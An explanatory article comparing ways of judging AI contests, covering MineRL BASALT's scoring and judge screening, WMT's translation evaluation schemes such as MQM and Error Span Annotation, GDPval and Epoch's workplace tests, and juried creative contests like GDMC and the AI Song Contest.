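The player ends an attempt by pressing Escape (in 2021, by throwing a snowball). Minecraft has no camera, so in the waterfall task the view at that moment counts as the picture. A program therefore has to recognise when it has succeeded. If it walks into a cave and straight out again without ending the attempt, it has not done the task.

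The tasks also differ in how much they depend on taste. Judges can assess the animal pen almost by checklist, but the waterfall has to be beautiful. For the house, the organisers said they preferred one slightly different from its neighbours to an exact copy, a preference that people can easily understand but that is very hard to put into a formula.

### One entry, from game world to final score

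In the 2022 contest, the organisers ran each house-building program in test worlds it had not seen in training. Minecraft generates each world from a number called a seed, so the same seed always produces the same village. The follow-up dataset, BEDD, lists 11 seeds for each task, so anyone can test a new program in the same places.

When a judge accepts a job, the software picks one of the four tasks at random, then chooses two videos whose comparison should most reduce uncertainty in the ranking. Both videos come from the same Minecraft seed, so neither program had an easier world. The judge reads the task description and can look at example videos with notes on what makes them good. The judge then answers specific questions about the two players, says which was better overall or calls a draw, and explains why in at least 100 characters.

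The researchers who compared Indian-language voices asked for the overall verdict first, which protects the judge's first impression. BASALT asked for it after a list of questions. That order makes the judge more likely to have noticed whether the player damaged the village, but the questions may also affect what the judge thinks is important. BASALT's order seems better for a task with written requirements, but it is probably worse for a matter of taste, such as which voice sounds nicer.

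The organisers then compute a TrueSkill score for each entry, separately for each task, because a program can be good at caves and bad at houses. To combine the four scores, they first normalise them:

normalised score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

Here x is the entry's TrueSkill score on the task, μ is the average over all entries, and σ is the standard deviation of the entries' scores, a measure of how widely they are spread. The final score is the average of the four normalised scores. (In 2022 the organisers added them up instead, which gives the same order.)

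Dividing by σ stops a task with widely spread scores from dominating the total. The original proposal did this without the "max", which can exaggerate small differences when all the entries are about equally good or equally bad. If σ on a task is 0.09 and one entry is 0.18 above the average, dividing by σ turns that tiny lead into 2.0, as large as an outstanding result on any other task. The organisers therefore added the "max" so that they never divide by less than 1, and the lead stays at 0.18.

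This example is close to what happened. The published house scores for 2021 have a spread of about 0.09, while TrueSkill's uncertainty estimate for a single entry on a single task was typically around 0.7. The differences between the house scores were almost certainly noise, and without the floor they would have counted for as much as the differences between the waterfall scores.

### How the arithmetic chose the 2021 winner

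In the 2021 contest, website visitors and the competitors themselves compared videos for a public leaderboard while teams were still submitting. AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contest, offered five $100 lottery prizes to attract these judges. Paid contractors who were not competing then judged the final, which removed the most obvious motive for sabotage.

Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that the public leaderboard never had enough comparisons to be reliable, and that the final ranking was completely different. Teams had been using the leaderboard to decide whether their changes were improvements. They had no other score to go by, since the contest was designed not to have one, and the retrospective suggests this as one reason for the low turnout. BASALT received 271 submissions, while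 its sister contest, in which programs searched for diamonds and were scored automatically, received 1,190.

A small group judged the final (the acknowledgements list eight people who made comparisons), and about 80% of their verdicts were draws. The organisers needed thousands of comparisons to get a reasonably stable ranking, and finished only about a week before the conference session.

These are the normalised scores of the top four of the 11 entries, which include the organisers' own baseline program:

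| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | mina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Make a waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.71 |
| Pen animals | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.08 |
| Build a village house | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Average of the four | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

KAIROS won the $5,000 first prize because of one very high score, on the waterfall task. It was seventh at finding caves and near the bottom at building houses, and without the waterfall task its average would have been slightly below zero. Obsidian was first or second on all four tasks but came second overall.

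The same published scores can be combined in other ways:

| Rule | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, spread floored at 1 (official) | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Mean, spread floored at 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Mean, no floor | 0.48 | 1.28 | 0.85 |
| Median of the official task scores | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

Obsidian wins under every rule except the official one. Even lowering the floor from 1 to 0.9 would have put it just ahead. The floor was meant to suppress noise in the house scores, but the cave and pen scores also had spreads below 1 (about 0.55 and 0.75), so it also reduced the weight of those two tasks, on which obsidian did best. Only the waterfall task, which KAIROS led by a wide margin, kept its full weight.

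This doesn't show that obsidian deserved to win. A median of four scores ignores the best and the worst, and an organiser may well want to reward one brilliant result. The data also can't show which of the two teams was better under the official rule. If each task score has an uncertainty of about 0.7 and the errors are independent, the gap between two teams' averages has an uncertainty of roughly 0.5. KAIROS led by 0.06, so it is only slightly more likely than not that it was ahead. Shah and colleagues accept that a second round of judging could plausibly have reordered the top three.

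An organiser with several tasks should therefore choose the combining rule before seeing any scores and base the floor on the uncertainty of the ratings instead of a round number. Computing the result under two or three other sensible rules is also worthwhile. If the winner changes, sharing the prize is probably fairer than insisting on the original rule's result.

### Screening the judges in 2022

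For the second contest, the organisers recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers needed at least 10,000 completed jobs and an acceptance rate of at least 99%. They also took a short multiple-choice quiz about Minecraft, including which creatures can hurt a player and what landing in water does. To pass, they had to get at least 65% of the checkboxes right, whether by ticking them or leaving them blank. Sixty-five people passed and took part. The busiest judge supplied about 10% of the answers, and around ten people gave more than 100 each, so fatigue may have affected their judgments.

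The organisers used the judges' written reasons to filter out low-quality answers. They looked for duplicates and irrelevant text, and threw out 417 answers, or 12% of the total, leaving 3,049. They found the method very helpful and recommend it to anyone running a similar contest. It probably works because it's hard to write a sensible sentence about two videos without watching them. Judges wrote about 37 words on average, and one judge complained that a player couldn't even climb the side of a mountain. But the organisers collected these answers between November 2022 and January 2023, and a lazy judge today could have a chatbot write a plausible reason of a hundred characters. Anyone using the method now should check that the reasons mention things that really happen in the videos being compared.

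Draws fell from about 80% to 28% for caves, 31% for waterfalls and 44% for both pens and houses. The new judges may have contributed, but several other things had also changed. The programs were better because OpenAI had released VPT, a model that had learned from Minecraft videos and could move around competently. The 2022 comparisons also included two human players and a program that pressed keys at random, both easy to tell apart from most entries. Milani and colleagues note that the change of platform may explain part of the fall. Showing the new judges a few dozen pairs of videos from 2021 would have been an easy way to separate these explanations.

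The judging cost $14,849, or nearly $5 per valid comparison and about $870 for each of the 17 players in the ranking. The guess in the 2021 proposal was $100 per submission. The organisers paid $3.75 per answer because they expected each one to take 15 minutes, but the average was about five, so the pay was roughly $44 an hour. House comparisons took a little over six minutes on average, although a single attempt could last 12 minutes, so many judges can't have watched both videos in full at normal speed. A small pilot would have revealed both facts before the organisers spent the money.

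### Humans and a random program on the leaderboard

The two human players, both organisers who knew the game well, finished far ahead of everyone else, with average scores of 2.43 and 2.17. GoUp, the winning team, averaged 0.73, the organisers' baseline −0.32 and the random program −1.35.

On a scale where the random program is 0 and the average of the two humans is 1, the winner, GoUp, scored 0.57 and the baseline scored 0.28. GoUp was further from the weaker human than from the baseline. The scale measures distances between ratings, so 0.57 doesn't mean that GoUp completed 57% of its tasks, but it is easier to understand than a TrueSkill score on its own.

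Reference players also affect the normalisation. The AI teams' published scores average below zero, so the organisers must have included the humans and the random program when they calculated μ and σ. A skilled person and a random program differ widely on any worthwhile task, so including them makes σ unlikely to collapse and the floor is needed less often. GoUp's win was more secure than KAIROS's the year before. GoUp had the best AI score on three of the four tasks and led on both the median and the mean. Second and third place were much closer, at 0.13 and 0.06.

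### What the detailed questions revealed

BEDD contains all the 2022 judges' answers, which come to 27,905 separate comparisons counting the specific questions. For the pen, judges answered six factual questions about each player, such as whether animals could escape and whether the pen had a gate. For the house, the only factual question was whether the player had harmed the village. In the rest, judges chose which player did better on points such as location, choice of blocks and match with the village's style. In every task, judges also said which player seemed more human-like.

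The answers explain results that the overall score can't. GoUp created waterfalls nearly as often as the humans did, but it placed and photographed them poorly. Milani and colleagues point out that a simple test of whether a waterfall exists would have missed this. In the cave task, GoUp was reasonably good at searching likely areas but still struggled to find caves. Milani and colleagues suspect that the weak part was the software that recognises caves, a diagnosis a team can act on. No AI entry beat the humans on any of the points.

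An organiser can also use the random program to check the judges. It should do badly on every question except "caused least harm", which Milani and colleagues exempt. If it doesn't do badly on the others, either the judges were careless or the questions measure something other than skill. A program that wanders about achieving nothing is unlikely to damage a village, so it can do well on the harm question without being careful. To reward carefulness, an organiser could count the harm answers only for players that completed the task.

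### Scripts in a contest about learning

The organisers hoped to encourage programs that learn from people, but the winning team, GoUp, relied heavily on ordinary programming. The team noticed that every task involved walking around, finding a target and then doing the job. It used a version of VPT for the walking, and thousands of hand-labelled pictures to train image-recognition software to find caves, animals and flat ground. It wrote scripts with fixed sequences of actions to build pillars, walls and doors.

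This broke no rules, as AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022* rules expressly allowed teams to hard-code their knowledge of the game. The approach dates from the 2021 proposal, which promised a "no-holds-barred" contest on the grounds that the real world doesn't restrict how people build AI systems. Teams were not allowed to extract hidden information from the game's software, because the real world offers no equivalent. The organisers also retrained the finalists' programs from the submitted code, with up to four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback, to check that the code produced the entries.

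Learning from live human feedback had done no better in 2021, when none of the top teams used it. KAIROS combined a learned navigator with hand-written routines. NotYourRL trained a model to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, but lacked time to collect human judgements and labelled the clips automatically. The model didn't visibly help, so the team left it out of the final entry, but still won the prize for creative research. Obsidian, which relied on imitating the demonstrations and used little knowledge of the game, was arguably closest to the contest's purpose. The organisers had hoped that counting all four tasks would favour general methods like obsidian's over task-specific coding, but their rule for combining the scores gave first place to a team that did exceptionally well on one task.

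Milani and colleagues accept that the scores diverged from the contest's intent. They say that entrants can usually find a way to place highly in such contests without following the intent. The diamond contest used strict rules to address this, but organisers then have to enforce the rules and keep explaining what is allowed. BASALT's open rules prompted hardly any questions in 2021. Its organisers preferred to let teams do as they liked and to pay separately for research the organisers found interesting.

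In 2022 the top three teams shared $14,000, and five advisers each awarded another $1,000 to the approach they found most valuable as research. Two advisers chose UniTeam, two chose KABasalt and one chose KAIROS. KABasalt and KAIROS had tried to learn from people's comparisons of videos, as the organisers had hoped, but both finished below the baseline program the organisers provided and won only research prizes.

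Giving separate prizes for ranking and research seems right. A single ranking can't reward both what works now and what might work later, and judges who watch videos can't tell how a program was made. But the ranking prizes were still worth nearly three times as much as the research awards, and most readers will remember only who came first.

The tasks may have been part of the problem. The organisers chose them because it is hard to write a formula that recognises a good village house. But a script that builds the same acceptable house every time is much easier to write. If only learning is to succeed, a task must be hard to script as well as hard to score by formula. The organisers could announce some tasks after the entries are in, so that nobody can script them. The 2021 proposal described a similar idea for the future, with programs that could follow any instruction given in plain English.

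The organisers' own recommendations are more practical. After the 2021 contest, they advised allowing three months for judging, providing more starting programs and better tutorials, and either making the public leaderboard accurate or removing it. In 2022 they replaced the leaderboard with a quick mark from 1 to 5, given by an organiser after watching one recording per task. This mark did not affect the final result. After the 2022 contest, they recommended a wider range of starting programs, so teams could see examples of the methods the contest was meant to promote.

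### Later uses of the benchmark

Researchers have continued to use the BASALT material since the contests ended. *Incremental Hierarchical Tucker Decomposition* (2024) uses the gameplay videos only as data to compress. *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024) reports on UniTeam's method under a new name, ZIP, and uses the contest's human rankings as part of its evidence. Reusing the rankings saves the cost of new judges, but it only works for programs that were in the contest. A new program needs new comparisons, and the rules in BEDD require human judges for any final result.

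*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) departs from that rule. It introduces Mirror, a program that learns without any record of which keys a human player pressed. One model, trained on videos of people playing, generates a short clip of what should happen next, and a second learns by practice which actions will make it happen. The researchers ran Mirror and several of the 2022 entries on the 11 published seeds and scored each attempt as pass or fail. For the waterfall, a pass meant placing the water and ending the attempt with the waterfall in view.

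| Task | Mirror | GoUp | UniTeam | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 82% | 36% | 64% | 95% |
| Make a waterfall | 36% | 36% | 0% | 100% |
| Pen animals | 0% | 18% | 0% | 95% |
| Build a village house | 0% | 91% | 0% | 100% |

With 11 worlds, each success adds nine percentage points, so small differences mean little. The larger differences show real progress by a program that learns from watching people, at least in finding caves. They also show how much GoUp depended on its scripts, since no learned program in the test built a house.

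The house result is a good argument for keeping human judges. GoUp did almost as well as a person on the pass-or-fail test, building houses in 10 of 11 worlds. But the judges in 2022 scored its houses 1.11, against 2.28 and 2.34 for the two humans, which puts it only about halfway between the average player and a skilled one. Readers can compare pass rates from one year to the next, however, and an organiser who keeps the test worlds fixed can publish both pass rates and judges' scores.

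## The case for trained specialists and written criteria

BASALT's judges had to pass only a short quiz about Minecraft, which was probably enough because most of the programs made mistakes that any player would notice. Mistakes in machine translation have become harder to see. A German translation can read well but differ in meaning from the English original, and a reader who knows only German can't tell. Supporters of specialist judging argue that a general preference is too coarse a measure for outputs this fluent, and they want judges who know the field and can point to specific errors.

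The longest-running test of this view is the yearly contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which began in 2006. In *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) write that using professional translators is an increasingly strict requirement because the systems have become so good.

### From ranking translations to marking their errors

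At the first two contests, judges gave each translation one score for keeping the meaning and another for reading well. From 2008 they ranked translations against one another, which took less effort and produced more agreement. In 2017 the organisers replaced ranking with Direct Assessment, in which a judge sees one translation and scores it from 0 to 100 (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, *Error Span Annotation*, 2024).

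The change seems to go against Shah and colleagues' finding that people compare more accurately than they score. But ranking is awkward when there are many entries and the texts are long. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, point out that a judge can't read every entry's version of a whole document side by side. If each judge sees only a few versions, some entries may be compared mostly with strong ones, and the organiser needs a statistical model to correct for this. A ranking also doesn't show how good the average translation is.

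Direct Assessment had problems too. Scores varied so much that the organisers had to collect many of them, and judges tended to reward fluency over accuracy. In 2023 the judges put the human translation first in only 2 of 8 language pairs, which critics took as a sign that they were missing errors. But human translations can no longer safely be assumed to deserve first place. In 2025, when professionals marked the errors, human translations still reached the top rank cluster in only 6 of 15 language pairs.

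Since 2021, a sister contest at WMT for automatic scoring software has used a stricter scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Trained experts mark each error, choose a category for it, such as terminology or style, and rate it minor or major. The experts give no overall score. A common formula calculates one:

score = −5 × (major errors) − 1 × (minor errors)

MQM separates entries well, but it can cost up to ten times as much per passage as Direct Assessment. For many smaller languages, there are hardly any trained MQM experts to hire.

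### One sentence through Error Span Annotation

In 2024, WMT's main contest adopted a compromise called Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which judges mark errors without categorizing them and then give a score. Kocmi and colleagues give the example of "I've entered the burrata dimension", which one system translated into German as "ich habe die Burrata-Dimension eingegeben". The German verb means to input something, such as a password, rather than to go into a place.

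1. The judge highlights the errors. Here these are "habe" and "eingegeben", which should have been "bin" and "eingetreten". If the system had left something out, the judge would highlight a special tag for missing text.
2. The judge gives each highlighted error a severity. A major error changes the meaning, for example, while a minor one is a slip in grammar or style.
3. With the highlights still visible, the judge scores the whole passage from 0 to 100. This translation got 70. Another, which turned chard into lard and collards into cabbages, got 17.

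The burrata sentence also shows why ESA doesn't use the MQM formula. The system chose one wrong verb, but German grammar spreads the mistake over two words. The formula would deduct 2 points if the judge marked both words as minor errors and 10 if both were marked as major. It also penalises length, since a passage that appears twice with the same errors loses twice as many points. The organisers therefore rank entries by the judges' own scores and use the highlights mainly to make judges look closely before scoring.

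### How ESA compares with the expert scheme

Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on English-to-German translations from the 2023 contest, produced by 12 systems and one human. Eight bilingual judges and ten translators used ESA, and ten experienced MQM specialists used MQM. In the table, a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per passage, averaged over judges | 34 s | 49 s |
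| Correlation between different groups of judges | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Correlation between the same judges' scores two months apart | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| The same, using only the order of the scores | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Pairs of entries placed in the same order as in the original MQM results | 94.9% | 94.9% |

The MQM specialists also earned twice the hourly wage. With both differences included, an ESA judgment cost about a third as much as an MQM one.

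The agreement figures are less convincing than they look because the two comparisons were set up differently. Both ESA groups used the same software. The MQM comparison was between the new specialists and those who judged the original contest, and the original specialists had used different software and seen the translations in a different order. They marked 3.37 errors per passage and the new ones 0.53, so some of the disagreement probably came from the set-up. Kocmi and colleagues also conclude that ESA judges agreed better with themselves, but the fourth row of the table favours MQM. The strongest result is in the last row, where ESA put 74 of 78 pairs of entries in the same order as an independent MQM evaluation. A repeat of MQM did no better, and the ESA judges needed no MQM training.

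ESA's highlights are less reliable than its scores. The researchers planted nonsense in some translations, turning "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" into "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". ESA judges highlighted the planted words 56% of the time, compared with 76% for the MQM specialists. But the ESA judges gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time. An organiser who wants to rank entries can use ESA, while a developer who wants a list of faults to fix may still need MQM.

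At WMT 2024, ESA separated 114 entries into 59 rank clusters, using about 750 judgments per entry. The previous year, Direct Assessment separated the same number of entries into 37 clusters, using 1,400 judgments per entry. The organisers' summary gives the increase in clusters as 37%, but the counts show 59%. The texts, entries and judges also changed between the two years, and Kocmi and colleagues warn against attributing the whole improvement to ESA. Still, clearer separation from about half the judgments is a good sign.

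### Choosing hard items

Specialists can't tell entries apart if the test items are too easy. Most scores in 2024 were close to 100, and the best translations into Spanish were nearly flawless. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of choosing harder test sets.

The first happened before any entry had translated anything. A program that predicts translation quality from the original text alone gave every paragraph a difficulty score. The organisers averaged the scores for each document, kept the hardest documents and threw out any that were hard only because they were garbled. They did this for news, speech and social media posts, but had too few texts of other kinds to select them this way. They also took their English news only from opinion pieces, which are written in a more complex style than ordinary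 reporting.

In the second step, after the systems had submitted their translations, the organisers sent judges the half of the material on which the translations differed most. Paying someone to score nearly identical translations of a paragraph reveals very little about which system is best.

The scores did spread out. For English to Chinese, the gap between the best and worst human-judged entries grew from 7.5 points in 2024 to 17.9 in 2025. The top score fell in all seven language pairs that used ESA in both years, although the judges and entries had also changed. But the scores now describe performance on difficult texts, and several of the lower entries might be perfectly good for translating simple emails.

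The 2025 contest covered 60 systems, 36 of them from participants, and people judged 16 language pairs. An automatic preliminary ranking helped to choose which systems they would see. For the 14 pairs that used ESA, the judges gave about 106,000 scores, which is roughly 2,100 hours of work at the reported average speeds. These judges included professional translators, university linguists and bilingual members of a paid expert panel. Each judge also completed the same task as everyone else working on that language pair, so that the organisers could estimate how strict and reliable each judge was.

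The Egyptian Arabic results are good evidence for using judges who know the field. Nine of the 19 ranked entries scored below 5 out of 100, including one the automatic ranking had placed first. The organisers observed that systems tended to write in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of newspapers, instead of the requested Egyptian Arabic. An Egyptian Arabic speaker would notice this immediately, but the organisers expect most automatic measures to miss it.

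### Judging several translations at once

WMT has since brought comparison back without giving up scores. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) tried adding side-by-side comparison to MQM in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. In July 2026, Zouhar and colleagues described a contrastive form of ESA, in which the judge sees several translations of the same document, highlights the errors in each and gives each a score. Seeing a mistake in one translation helps the judge spot the same mistake in another, and the judge has to read the original only once.

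The researchers first changed only the instructions and still showed judges one translation at a time. Scores went up in steps of five, and each range had a practical meaning. A score of 85 or more meant the translation needed little or no proofreading, 45 to 60 meant it was usable after substantial revision, and 20 or below meant someone should start again. With these instructions, the average gap between two judges' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 points to 13.4, but each passage took about 16 seconds longer to judge.

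In the main experiment, professional translators judged ten Japanese translations of each English text, with one to four on the screen at a time. A human had written one of the ten.

| Translations on screen | Time per passage | Gap between two judges | Gap when a judge repeats a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 s | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 55.4 s | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 53.7 s | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 s | 19.0 | 8.4 |

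Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing judges three outputs at a time. This was the fastest option, saving 31% of the time, and judges agreed with each other most. It didn't make judges more consistent with themselves, and they were less consistent when shown two, for no obvious reason.

Showing translations together could also be unfair to an entry that appears beside a very good one. The researchers checked this by comparing the scores the same translation received when shown with stronger and weaker ones. Appearing with stronger translations lowered its score by about half a point on average, and by up to 1.4 points on one measure when three were on the screen. This effect is small compared with most of the differences between entries, but it could matter when two are nearly level. Choosing at random which translations appear together spreads the effect evenly, so an organiser can rank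 entries by their average scores without a Bradley–Terry model.

WMT adopted contrastive ESA for its 2026 contest. WMT (2026) also planned to have people judge every entry except obviously broken ones and to stop publishing preliminary results based on automatic scores. To make the human judging affordable, it planned to use dynamic sampling, choosing what to judge next as the scores come in.

The 2026 contest also raised a question that only human judges can settle. WMT encouraged its human translators to correct machine output instead of starting from scratch. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) used an AI judge to rank the entries. The corrected translations had an average rank of 1.3, and those people had written from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected translations may be better, but AI judges may also prefer translations that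 stay close to the structure of the original, as machine output tends to. Kim and colleagues left the question to the official human evaluation.

### Practitioners judging professional work

The same approach can be used for other professions. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests AI systems on work from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on their own work, and completed each one. Others in the same occupation then compared that work with an AI system's version, without knowing which was which, and judged which was better or whether they were equally good.

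Readers can use the professional's work as a reference point, like the human players on BASALT's leaderboard. In the first results, on 220 tasks, the best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. In *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026), OpenAI reported 83.0% for its own new model, up from 70.9% for GPT-5.2. These figures count ties as successes, so the professional's work was better in 17% of the comparisons with GPT-5.4.

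Two practitioners judging the same work agreed 71% of the time, and an AI grader that OpenAI built agreed with practitioners 66% of the time. The five-point difference suggests that the grader is a fairly good substitute, but it doesn't show whether the grader would rank close competitors correctly, because a grader could agree with people on most comparisons and still favour a particular style whenever the two versions are close.

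In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

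GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. An organiser who used only Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks would have rated the two models about equal. The simplest explanation is that the graders noticed faults that benchmarks don't measure. The gap may also reflect the kind of work Epoch does, and another employer could find a smaller gap or the opposite order.

Epoch's results look much worse for AI than GDPval's, but neither can replace the other because the two tests used different standards of comparison. GDPval compared AI with one professional's attempt at a task that came with its instructions and files. Epoch compared it with the standard of a particular workplace, where good work may depend on knowing what colleagues have already tried and what readers care about. Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good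 reason not to use them as graders.

### What specialist judging costs

A GDPval comparison took a practitioner more than an hour on average. At $50 an hour, each would cost over $50, compared with about $5 in BASALT's 2022 contest. Few organisers could afford thousands of comparisons at that price.

Because specialists are scarce, a result can depend on very few people. Kocmi and colleagues list only one judge for English to Czech in 2025 and one for Czech to German. The Czech to German judge gave 8,691 scores, which would take about 195 hours at the reported speed. If that judge disliked informal German, every informal translation would get a lower score. Professional experience also doesn't guarantee that judges will agree. The correlation between judges on the shared tasks ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, and it was only 0.23 for Chinese, which had 39 judges.

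Specialists can also work for someone with a stake in the result. In 2025 the AI company Cohere supplied its own employees as the judges for English to Italian. Cohere had also entered the contest, and Tom Kocmi, the lead organiser, works there. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a copy of the 2026 conference programme, lists Kocmi as first author of both the official findings and the paper on Cohere's entry. There is no sign that these ties helped Cohere in 2025. Its main entry ranked between fifth and seventh in Italian and either fifth or sixth in Czech, where Charles University supplied the judging. OpenAI also competes in GDPval, the test it runs, although a rival came top in the first results. An organiser in this position should at least have outsiders rejudge a sample without seeing the entries' names.

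Written criteria cause a different problem, because judges can only apply the rules that someone thought to write. Serbian uses both the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets, and the 2025 contest specified Cyrillic. Some judges marked every word of Latin-script translations as wrong, regardless of quality, and scored them anywhere from 10 to 90. An experienced researcher who rechecked the Serbian results also found invented words that nobody had marked and correct passages marked as errors. The 2026 instructions for contrastive ESA require a score of 0 for a translation in the wrong language but don't mention the wrong alphabet.

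The same researcher then rejudged nine translations of 40 documents and noticed some exceptionally good passages, which moved away from the original's wording but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. ESA has no way to mark such passages, so the researcher added "rewards" for them. GemTrans, which had finished eighth or ninth, earned rewards for 5.7% of its words, more than the human translator and far more than several entries ranked above it. It also made many grammatical errors, so its official rank may well have been fair, but a developer who saw only the error marks would not have known what it did well.

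This matters most for texts valued partly for their style. In 2025, stories received the highest scores of any kind of text, and the best system scored 98.4 on stories translated into Japanese. One reason is that the organisers had too few stories to pick out the hard ones. Kocmi and colleagues suggest another reason, that a translation can contain no errors and still lose the author's voice and the reader's enjoyment.

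## The case for juries in creative contests

Supporters of juries want people who know the art form to decide which story, song or design is best. They also want criteria that are stated, so that jurors consider the same things, but loose enough to let them reward an unexpected idea.

The opposing view is that artists make songs and stories for an audience, so the audience should decide. On this view, a critic who dislikes a popular song has no better taste than the public. VPRO, the Dutch public broadcaster that ran the first AI Song Contest in 2020, told visitors to its voting page that the winner was "up to you", although their points counted for only half of the result.

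Artists can also judge one another. Only verified artists could vote in the peer ballot for the first AI Music Awards, in November 2026, and they could not vote for their own work. Lawrence (2026), in *Xania Monet Wins Four at the First AI Music Awards*, had wondered whether these voters would favour the same artists as the charts, and they did. This is weak evidence that the two methods agree, because the voters had presumably seen the charts.

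### A jury for Minecraft settlements

The Generative Design in Minecraft competition (GDMC) has used a jury since 2018. Each team writes a program that builds a whole settlement on a map the team has not seen, a much more open task than building a single village house, as in BASALT. *Impressions of the GDMC AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft* (2021) explains that the organisers deliberately chose a task without a computable score. The judges include game designers, architects, city planners, AI researchers, people who modify Minecraft, and volunteers.

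Judges explore several settlements built by each program, then score the program from 0 to 10 in each of four categories. Adaptability is how well the settlements suit their terrain and surroundings. Functionality is what they offer a player and the villagers. Narrative is how well a settlement suggests its own history and inhabitants. Aesthetics is mainly about avoiding mistakes that a person sees at once, such as a badly placed or badly proportioned building, and less about beauty.

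These criteria leave room for unexpected ideas. The founding paper, *Generative Design in Minecraft (GDMC), Settlement Generation Competition* (2018), gives judges a list of questions for each category and tells them that the list is incomplete. The last adaptability question is whether the settlement adapts to the map in any other way, so judges can reward an idea that the list doesn't cover. Judges are also asked whether the settlements differ from map to map, which discourages entrants from repeating one clever design everywhere.

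The score in each category is the average over all the judges, according to *Exploring Minecraft Settlement Generators with Generative Shift Analysis* (2023). The final score is the average of the four categories. These are the results from GDMC's *2024 Settlement Generation Competition*:

| Team | Adaptability | Functionality | Narrative | Aesthetics | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecificProtagonist | 5.32 | 5.57 | 7.11 | 6.41 | 6.10 |
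| Shadow Wizard Money Gang | 5.02 | 5.08 | 4.45 | 5.45 | 5.00 |
| PanderWorld | 2.80 | 5.45 | 5.55 | 5.23 | 4.76 |
| Niels-NTG | 2.55 | 4.68 | 4.43 | 5.70 | 4.34 |
| Last Minute | 2.77 | 1.82 | 1.91 | 4.05 | 2.64 |

The winning program simulates villagers who gather materials and build with them. Trees regrow to supply the lumberjacks, and a player can watch the whole settlement develop. The settlement therefore has a real history, which probably explains its high narrative score. The runner-up divided the land into districts, walled the city and ran country roads out from its gates. PanderWorld built an underground home for pandas. Niels-NTG built a library that catalogues an archive of research papers, and won a separate award for the best underground structure.

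Naming narrative as a judging criterion seems to have encouraged teams in the Generative Design in Minecraft (GDMC) competition to work on it. GDMC's *Settlement Generation Challenge 2019* reports that the judges praised how well the settlements fitted their terrain but wanted more narrative from every entry. That year the organisers added an optional contest, introduced in *Generative Design in Minecraft* (2019), for programs that also write a chronicle of their settlement. The 2022 winner, described in *Believable Minecraft Settlements by Means of Decentralised Iterative Planning* (2023), scored 6.83 for narrative and 7.08 for aesthetics, far above the previous bests, although scores from different years come from different panels.

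The 2025 contest kept the four categories and was to have both expert and public judges, according to the IEEE Conference on Games' call, *GDMC*. The organisers could also give an innovation award to a technically impressive entry that scored badly. The contest entered its ninth year in 2026. An unsigned overview from Game Industry Library reports that most teams still rely on hand-designed rules and that modern generative AI has done poorly with the judges, except at writing chronicles. At least four of the five 2024 entries relied on such rules.

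In 2024 the GDMC organisers sent the maps to the teams, who ran their own programs and returned the results. A team could run its program ten times and send back the best settlement. Most teams share their code, so others could check, but organisers copying GDMC should run the programs themselves because it is safer.

### A jury and a public vote for songs

The AI Song Contest combines a jury with a public vote. Its entrants are teams of people who use AI to help write a song. *AI Song Contest* (2020) studied 13 of these teams, with 61 members in total, and *‘We are Not Groupies⋯ We are Band Aids’* (Burgoyne and Koops, 2021) analysed all the votes from the contest's first year.

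The public rated each song from 0 to 3 for originality, lyrics, the quality of the song and "Eurovision-ness". A jury of three researchers in music and AI gave up to 6 points for effective and creative use of AI, and up to 2 each for expanding creativity, furthering understanding, and diversity and collaboration. The jurors listened to the songs, read each team's account of its process, and met to discuss the entries. The final score was the jury's score plus the public's average, each out of 12.

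The table gives the top three in 2020 and in 2025, when the jury had 29 members. The 2025 figures are from ESCXTRA's *Genealogy from Brazil win the AI Song Contest 2025 in Amsterdam* (2025).

| Year | Team | Jury | Public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Uncanny Valley | 10 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| 2020 | Dadabots × Portrait XO | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |
| 2020 | Can AI Kick It | 10 | 7.8 | 17.8 |
| 2025 | Genealogy | 7.8 | 10.7 | 18.6 |
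| 2025 | Nikki | 10.5 | 7.7 | 18.2 |
| 2025 | Auditory Nerve | 6.7 | 10.5 | 17.2 |

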